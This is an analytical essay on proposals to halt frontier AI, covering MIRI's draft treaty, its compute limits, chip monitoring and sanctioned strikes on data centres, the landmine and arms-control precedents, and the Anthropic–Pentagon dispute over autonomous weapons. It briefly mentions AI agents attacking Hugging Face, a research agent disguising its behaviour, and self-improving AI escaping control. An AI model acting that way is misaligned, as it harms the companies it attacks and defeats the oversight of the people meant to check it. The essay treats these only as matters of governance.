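A treaty without the major powers could still be a good result for Stop Killer Robots. It would create a standard for judging every army, and arms companies might hesitate to build weapons that dozens of governments could not buy. The experience with landmines also suggests a danger. A treaty member that faces Russian drones may one day want autonomous weapons for the same reasons that Finland wanted mines.

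For halt advocates, a treaty without the major powers would be worth less. Aguirre valued the weapons campaign mainly as practice for those powers, and the United States and Russia would get no practice if Austria, Mexico and a hundred other countries wrote a ban without them.

### What MIRI's treaty would require

A halt to AI needs the participation of the countries that build the most capable systems, and its supporters have been drafting treaties with that in mind for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium modeled partly on the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. MIRI's draft of November 2025 is much more detailed and would restrict the computing used for training, the chips themselves, and research that would reduce the need for those chips.

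Under MIRI's proposal, training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs, would be illegal. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in the data centre, and smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is a tenth of the one PauseAI proposed in 2024, and some models already trained by 2025 exceed it. People could keep using those models, but could not train them further by more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

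To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden clusters by tracing sales, watching electricity use and talking to informants. Factories would report their new chips.

The number 16 makes sense given how little such a cluster can compute. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At half that speed, which is realistic, they would take about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, where monitoring begins, and four years to reach the forbidden 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a legal cluster could therefore avoid the paperwork, but would be unlikely to train a large model before anyone noticed.

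That protection would not last if research continued. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years it would be 1/81 of the original amount, and the garage cluster could do in 18 days what used to take it four years. So MIRI would also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list.

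Inspecting research is harder than counting chips. MIRI estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview them, keep track of where they work and put auditors in the riskiest organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. These measures might catch a large secret project, but MIRI concedes that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be difficult to find. Human rights campaigners might also ask how a government like China's would use a list of scientists to watch.

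The United States and China would run the agreement through its executive council, which appoints the chief administrator, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. Only the council could amend the treaty, though other members could make recommendations. This is the reverse of the Ottawa process, in which the great powers could only accept or reject the text.

MIRI's proposed treaty also brings back the CCW's problem, because its council acts by consensus. A country that suspects another of hiding chips can ask for a surprise inspection, and inspectors must get access within 24 hours of the council's order. But the United States could block an order to inspect a suspicious site in Nevada, and China could do the same for a site in Inner Mongolia. The treaty partly makes up for this by giving both governments all the information the staff collect and letting each draw its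 own conclusions from its own spying. In practice, the two powers would police each other, and surprise inspections would mainly apply to other countries.

### What a holdout can do

| | Landmine treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nobody in particular; 40 ratifications brought it into force | The United States and China first, then any country where somebody could build superintelligence |
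| What members check | Destroyed stockpiles and cleared land, mostly through one another's annual reports | Where chips are and what they compute, how companies train models, and what researchers work on |
| What one holdout can do | Injure people where it lays mines, and frighten its neighbours into leaving | Build a superintelligence that, on MIRI's premises, endangers everyone |
| How members enforce it | Public criticism, fact-finding missions and national criminal law | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes |
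| What happens to a member that leaves | Its duties end six months after it gives notice | It gives a year's notice and must hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be attacked |

When only some countries join a treaty, the effect on landmines can differ from the effect on the risk of superintelligence. Suppose ten countries each lay the same number of mines and eight of them stop. The number of new mines falls by 80%. Suppose instead that ten countries could each build a superintelligence, and that each has an independent 10% chance of doing so within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. If eight countries stop and the other two carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 19%, a reduction of about 71%.

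So an incomplete ban on superintelligence can still be worth having, even if one holdout could defeat it. But the example wrongly treats all ten countries as equally likely to succeed. If one of the two holdouts has a 90% chance of succeeding, the overall risk is at least 90%, however many other countries sign. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A treaty between those two countries alone would therefore gain more time than one among a hundred countries with no frontier AI companies.

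A holdout would also need thousands of advanced chips to build a frontier model, and treaty members could use export controls to cut it off. A landmine, by contrast, costs a few dollars, and insurgents can make one from fertiliser. For now, a single violation of the AI treaty would be far worse than a violation of the landmine treaty, but easier to prevent. How long that remains true depends on the research ban, which would be the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to check.

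### Bombs as a means of disarmament

If cutting off the supply failed, MIRI would let any member take what it calls protective actions against a country or group that is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

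The argument for allowing such attacks is that if a superintelligence would kill everyone, destroying one data centre at night does little harm by comparison, and a government that knows the attack will come may never build the data centre. MIRI adds that states would probably attack whatever a treaty allowed, so it is better for the treaty to state the conditions for an attack.

Humanitarian disarmament groups would have several reasons to object to MIRI's draft treaty. Their own treaties rely on shaming governments, while two nuclear powers would control this one. The draft requires attacks to be necessary and proportionate, but members need only limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of war is stricter because it forbids any attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, whatever the mission requires.

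The legal basis for striking first is also doubtful. MIRI relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would extend that to an imminent attack, but far fewer to a training run that might produce something dangerous. The promise not to retaliate would also bind only members, and the plan is most dangerous against the holdouts that could do the most with their own chips. If Russia stayed outside the treaty and an American missile hit a Russian data centre, nothing in the agreement would stop Russia from firing back.

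Not everyone in the disarmament world is a pacifist, and disarmament has sometimes followed a threat of force. In 2013, while the United States was preparing to bomb Syria for using sarin, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and let inspectors oversee the destruction of its declared stockpile. The organisation that sent the inspectors won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. But Syria had not declared everything, and UN-backed investigators found that it used sarin again in 2017. The threat led Syria to join the treaty and destroy a large amount of its chemical weapons, but a ban on superintelligence would need complete compliance.

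A disarmament group could also support the rest of the draft without the article on protective actions. MIRI acknowledges that similar agreements usually leave the threat of such actions unspoken. Removing the article would make the treaty easier to defend in public, but the great powers could still bomb data centres, and they would no longer face the conditions MIRI wrote to restrain them. ICAN might find that no better, since it regards threats of mass killing as wrong in themselves. However, a threat to destroy a building full of chips is much less terrible than a threat to destroy a city.

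### Strategic arms control as a precedent

In most respects, strategic arms control is the closer precedent. MIRI takes its rules on spy satellites from missile treaties and its surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its training limit resembles the 150-kiloton cap that a 1974 treaty placed on underground nuclear tests. The governments that made these agreements distrusted each other and had the means to check compliance. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched.

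Arms control usually leaves both sides with enough weapons to deter an attack, which makes cheating less tempting. If one country secretly keeps ten extra missiles, the other still has hundreds, and the balance hardly changes. A country that secretly builds a superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage at once if it could control the system, but everyone would lose if it couldn't. AI inspectors therefore have to catch even small violations early, whereas missile inspectors could miss a few weapons without much effect on the balance.

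The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also resembles the draft, in that nearly every country belongs to it and it gives a few powers special treatment. Most people consider it a success, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left it and built them too. The world has survived those four failures. MIRI thinks even one superintelligence built outside its agreement would be about as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war, so its treaty would have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

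Arms control also depends on major powers getting along well enough to keep their agreements. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had no expiry date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

Humanitarian campaigning could still influence researchers, which arms control does badly. MIRI expects that most researchers want to obey the law and keep a respectable job, and that making dangerous research socially unacceptable would have a large effect. Stigma has to reach thousands of soldiers and insurgents to stop the use of mines, but few people can build a frontier model, and many of them already worry about what they are building. Stigma would not stop a determined government, but fewer people might be willing to work for it.

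### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

MIRI wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Governments talked about the danger much more after the attack on Hugging Face, but by the autumn of 2026 neither the United States nor China had accepted a limit on its own AI development.

The American position is the clearer of the two. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's statement on that week. Two months later American diplomats in Geneva were weakening a text on autonomous weapons, even though the military has far less to lose from it than from a halt to frontier AI. Nothing the United States did in 2026 suggests that it would let Chinese inspectors approve training runs in Texas, though a president can change course quickly,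 and a serious accident might persuade him to.

China's position is harder to judge. Beijing's hostile reply to Amodei's plan does not show how it would respond to an offer without a blockade on chips. Chinese officials do recognise the risk. The safety framework that China's standards committee published in September 2025 lists loss of human control among the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2024, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though that agreement required little of either country and included no inspections.

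MIRI's draft would offer China more than Amodei does. China would have a veto and an equal seat, and MIRI admits that the United States would give up its technological lead. China could also keep putting existing models into its factories, where much of its effort already goes. But a ban on designing better AI chips would keep China behind in chips for as long as the agreement lasted, and foreign inspectors would be in its data centres. Inspectors could supply the trust that the two-state game requires, but they can't arrive until both governments trust each other enough to sign.

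For this reason, MIRI describes a possible path that starts with joint declarations and exchanges of information, moves to advance notice of large training runs, and only later reaches binding limits. One of the early steps, the hotline, now exists, but the two countries could keep it for decades without taking the next step, much as Washington and Moscow kept theirs while building more missiles.

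Other governments are more willing. On 21 September 2026, leaders from several continents issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They asked companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when AI passed certain capability thresholds.

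The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 signatures to the call, but two are from Finland and one is from the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. Aguirre counted 22 countries, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 and the Commission. The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, India and Japan are missing, although the call stayed open for others to join.

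The leaders did not ask anyone to stop or even slow down, so a lead strategist could support every item. Two days later, Amodei and Sam Altman made similar requests in a briefing to the Security Council, where they called for common testing standards. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the heads of AI companies as pleading with the UN to control what they were building. These requests are useful to a halt advocate mainly because the proposed institution could later verify stricter rules if states ever agreed on them.

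The signatories also have more influence over AI than their lack of frontier companies suggests. The Netherlands signed, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Landmine campaigners had no similar influence, since no small country could stop Russia from making mines. A coalition that controlled part of the chip supply could make a halt harder to refuse, even for a great power. But ASML depends on American parts, and its biggest customers are in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments had not signed. The Netherlands would also risk a conflict with the United States, the ally that protects it, if it used ASML to put pressure on Washington.

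## Military AI, present harms and trust in whoever leads

Until governments agree on a treaty, the most specific limits on an army's use of a frontier model may be those in its contract with the developer. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out over two such limits. Anthropic's leaders want democracies to have stronger militaries than their rivals, but they refused to let the department use Claude in a kind of weapon that campaigners want to ban. Lead strategists and disarmament groups had reached the same conclusion for different reasons.

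### What Anthropic refused and what it supplied

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. In the directive, which Notebookcheck quotes, he asked for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic's contracts contained two such constraints. Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to drop them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

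Amodei refused on 26 February. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) sets out which uses he accepted and why:

| Use | Anthropic's position | Amodei's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning, cyber operations | Supplied | Democracies need AI to defend themselves and defeat autocratic adversaries |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Refused | It is incompatible with democratic values, and the law has not caught up with AI |
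| Partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine | Supported in principle | They are vital to the defence of democracy |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Refused for now | Today's models are too unreliable, and proper oversight does not exist |

Amodei thinks domestic mass surveillance is wrong even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He has no such objection to fully autonomous weapons, which he thinks "may prove critical for our national defense". He offered to help the department make them more reliable, but it did not accept.

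A disarmament group would not have made that offer. WILPF, the women's peace league whose disarmament programme Ray Acheson directs, told the UN that AI lacks the compassion needed for complex ethical choices and cannot interpret the law of war accurately. Better engineering might improve a weapon's compliance with the law, but it would not give the weapon compassion.

Amodei's refusal also covers fewer weapons than the campaigners' proposed ban. He objects to weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely". An officer who switches on a sentry gun every evening is arguably still in the loop, but Stop Killer Robots would ban the gun if it fires at people. His objection to surveillance protects only Americans, since he supports lawful intelligence work abroad. An international campaign could hardly put Americans' privacy ahead of other people's.

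The quarrel did not end Anthropic's work for the security services. In June the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* mentioned reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, to carry out offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Amodei had already written, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), that Anthropic and the department had much more in common than differences. He offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost while the military found a replacement.

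### How the dispute stands

Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, said the military had no interest in the uses Anthropic had forbidden, which were mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have barely constrained the department, and its real objection was to a supplier having a veto. Emil Michael, an under secretary, cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael said the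 episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding.

Hegseth had issued two designations against the company under different laws, and the courts have so far ruled differently on them. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the March designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

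The majority in Washington reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so it could deny the military a function it relies on. They did not doubt the company's good intentions, but thought its motive did not matter under this law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage and deception, and a contractor who openly enforces a restriction is doing neither. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

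On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Five weeks later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would. But the Pentagon's technology chief had confirmed in September that 90% of its classified AI workload had already left Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

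The episode resembles the race between companies described at the start, because Anthropic held back alone and a competitor took the contract. A company can restrain an army only while the army would find that company hard to replace. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Hegseth swiftly signed a deal with OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use".

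### Allies for the moment

Human Rights Watch, which belongs to the movement against autonomous weapons, sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon but did not rely on the company. It noted that Hegseth's January memo had apparently dropped a requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. As a remedy, it proposed that the governments then meeting in Geneva strengthen the draft treaty.

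The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has campaigned with disarmament groups for years, responded in much the same way. In its *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark commended both Anthropic and OpenAI for their stand on human control, though within days the praise for OpenAI looked premature. He wanted lawmakers to turn the companies' limits into law, so that people's safety would not depend on a company's internal policy. He also wanted a worldwide ban on fully autonomous weapons, even if engineers could make them effective, because they could escalate conflicts and spread to terrorists. Amodei had left open the possibility of such weapons.

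IHRB, an institute that works on business and human rights, found Anthropic's caution about weapons "particularly significant". By November other campaigners were more sceptical. *Anthropic's prospectus* (Overton, 2026) uses the company's own share prospectus to argue that AI safeguards and human oversight have serious limits in war. Overton wrote the piece for Action on Armed Violence, a British group that records the harm explosive weapons do.

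These groups can defend Anthropic's refusal without sharing its aims, much as a pacifist might defend a soldier who refuses an unlawful order. But if China fielded autonomous weapons that worked well, strategists who want democracies to lead in AI would see an urgent reason for democracies to have them too, while campaigners would see another reason for a treaty. The campaigners would still oppose American autonomous weapons if China refused to sign.

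### People killed now and people who might be

Some critics think the focus on extinction takes attention away from the harm AI already does. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic has focused on possible future catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected harm from current systems, including ordinary chatbot errors.

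Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about the Pentagon dispute. She thinks the attention to companies' "red lines" obscures how armies are coming to treat generative AI as a valid way to choose targets. She considers it too inaccurate for that, and often right only about half the time. Accuracy varies widely with the task, but even a far more accurate system could do a great deal of harm. If software proposed 1,000 targets and 95% were correct, 50 would be wrong, and a person approving them in a hurry might catch few of those.

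Establishing what AI contributed to a particular death can be difficult. In March 2026 a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault for a strike during the war with Iran, and suggested that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. EurAsian Times reported that nobody yet knew whether an AI model had helped to select the target. Outdated data could mislead a human analyst as easily as a machine. Jill Tokuda, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, asked for an impartial review of whether AI had already caused deaths in the war.

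A halt advocate would answer Khlaaf that if AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, far more than autonomous weapons have caused. But the 1% is a guess, and a campaigner can fairly ask why a guess should outweigh people whose deaths investigators can document. The calculation also leaves out what a campaign would achieve. The same ten diplomats who might get a rule on targeting into a treaty might make no difference to whether anyone builds a superintelligence.

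It is less clear whether the two causes compete. Ministers and newspaper readers have limited time, but FLI has worked on both causes for years. Its fear of superintelligence is partly why it joined the weapons campaign, so it would be strange to blame that fear for taking effort from the campaign. Khlaaf's criticism applies better to companies, which can use warnings about a distant catastrophe to look responsible while they sell unreliable products.

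### Whether the same rules would serve both

SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments and conflict, concluded that responsible practices among the people who develop AI can address the full range of risks to peace and security, a finding it summed up as "Different diagnostics, same cure" (SIPRI, 2025). In his February statement, Tegmark proposed the single principle that people should keep meaningful control of all AI systems, especially those that could kill.

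Research on global catastrophes gives some support to this view. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026 Risk 4* (2025) warns that machine learning systems may behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, which could violate the law of war or make a conflict spiral out of control. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke also note that experts increasingly ask whether military AI could contribute to a worldwide disaster.

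Some rules would help with both problems. A law could require developers to test a model under the conditions in which people will use it, keep a record of its actions and report serious failures. Inspectors could use the record to find out why a drone hit a wedding, or to discover that a research agent had been disguising its behaviour. Disarmament campaigners and halt advocates could lobby for that law together even if they disagreed about which problem mattered more.

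Other safety measures divide them. Much AI safety research is about making models reliably do what people want. The more it succeeds, the weaker Amodei's objection to putting a model in charge of a weapon becomes. MIRI would welcome a genuine solution to the control problem, but WILPF might see it only as a way for armies to get more reliable weapons.

### Whether a halt would stop the weapons

A halt to frontier AI would probably not affect most autonomous weapons, because they do not need frontier AI. Stop Killer Robots' definition of an autonomous weapon does not require AI, and the definition quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) does not depend on how advanced the software is.

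ForcesWatch's *The AI arms race* explains how software recognises targets. A developer trains a model on labelled pictures until it learns which shapes and edges go with each label. The model can then calculate how likely a new picture is to match a label. It doesn't need to be able to write an essay or plan a cyberattack, and it is cheap to train compared with models that can.

Take an army that trains such a model on a million photographs of military vehicles. The training goes through the collection 300 times, and each photograph requires 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> calculations each time. These are invented but realistic figures. The total is

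10<sup>6</sup> × 300 × 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> = 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations.

MIRI's draft treaty would start monitoring training at 10<sup>22</sup> operations, more than a hundred times as much. A cluster of 16 chips, which the draft would leave unmonitored, could finish the smaller training run in about three hours. PauseAI would also permit narrow systems such as those that find cancer in medical scans, which use much the same technique as systems that find tanks.

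Most proposed halts would also let armies keep the general-purpose models they already have. FLI's 2025 statement would not affect existing models, and MIRI would let people keep using them. A military planner with access to Claude or a competing model could therefore keep using it to summarise intelligence or suggest targets.

A halt could still prevent weapons that need much better AI, such as swarms of thousands of drones that plan an attack together, or new weapons invented by an AI. But governments that had given up superintelligence might put more engineers and money into narrow military systems, which the agreement would allow. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, but a disarmament group asked to support a halt would have good reason to ask for limits on weapons at the same time.

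### The MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon did not win it lasting trust. On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape control while racing to build it first. The statement declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's attempt to "amass power in the name of the greater good". About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026).

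The Center specifically accused Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

Many leading halt advocates signed, including Nate Soares of MIRI, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, the heads of PauseAI and PauseAI US, and Tegmark and Aguirre of FLI. Other signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed, although it was OpenAI's agents that had attacked his company. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center, said that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" but see the danger in a company that mistakes its own dominance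 for the common good.

The statement does not call for a pause, a treaty or a speed limit, so it is easy to see how they could all sign. The text quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) ends differently, with a call to curb Anthropic's "political influence" and reject its bid for technological dominance. Both versions call on people to oppose one company's power without calling for the industry to slow down.

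If Anthropic closed tomorrow and its researchers and customers went to ten smaller companies, someone who feared one company's dominance would be relieved. Soares would have little reason to be, since any of the ten might build an uncontrollable system. Armstrong and his co-authors found that the risk usually rises with the number of competitors, so breaking up the leader could make the race more dangerous. Verdon could favour the break-up because it would speed up AI development.

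Aguirre asked Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too. That is a position against racing, but it is Aguirre's, not the coalition's.

None of the signatories named on the statement's website lists Stop Killer Robots, ICAN or Human Rights Watch as an affiliation. Those groups may not have been interested in a dispute over a stock-market listing. They also have no special reason to prefer one AI company to another, because they want rules that apply even to well-meaning owners of weapons.

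### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic had answered a similar charge in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson saying the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about AI's benefits and risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen its safeguards.

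Anthropic had weakened that policy in February. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, defended the change by arguing that nobody would benefit if Anthropic alone stopped training models while its competitors carried on, according to Fortune. The new version commits the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. Kaplan's reasoning is a standard argument for keeping a lead, and it may be right, but the commitment to match rivals requires little of Anthropic if those rivals do little about safety.

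On the charge about investors, a prospectus that includes both advantages and risks does not prove duplicity, because a company that sells shares has to disclose both. FLI has better evidence in what Anthropic does. According to the prospectus, Claude writes over 90% of the company's code, and Anthropic may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Once investors have paid for that progress, slowing down will be harder to justify to them.

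Halt advocates had complained about Anthropic's language before. In June, after the company wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, ControlAI called the wording "deliberately vague" in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a commenter replied that the company had at least promised to organise talks on self-improvement and publish the results. That promise is a real commitment, but it is limited to discussion.

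Karpf does not think that finding a more trustworthy company would solve the problem. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but expects commercial ambition to outweigh conscience when the two conflict. He applies this reasoning to Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Bank supervisors have influence, he argues, because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas an AI company could make its evaluators leave. He adds that the evaluators might earn a fraction of what the engineers beside them do, and would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking. In November Amodei proposed that the law should require companies to accept evaluators, which would address the risk of removal but not the difference in pay.
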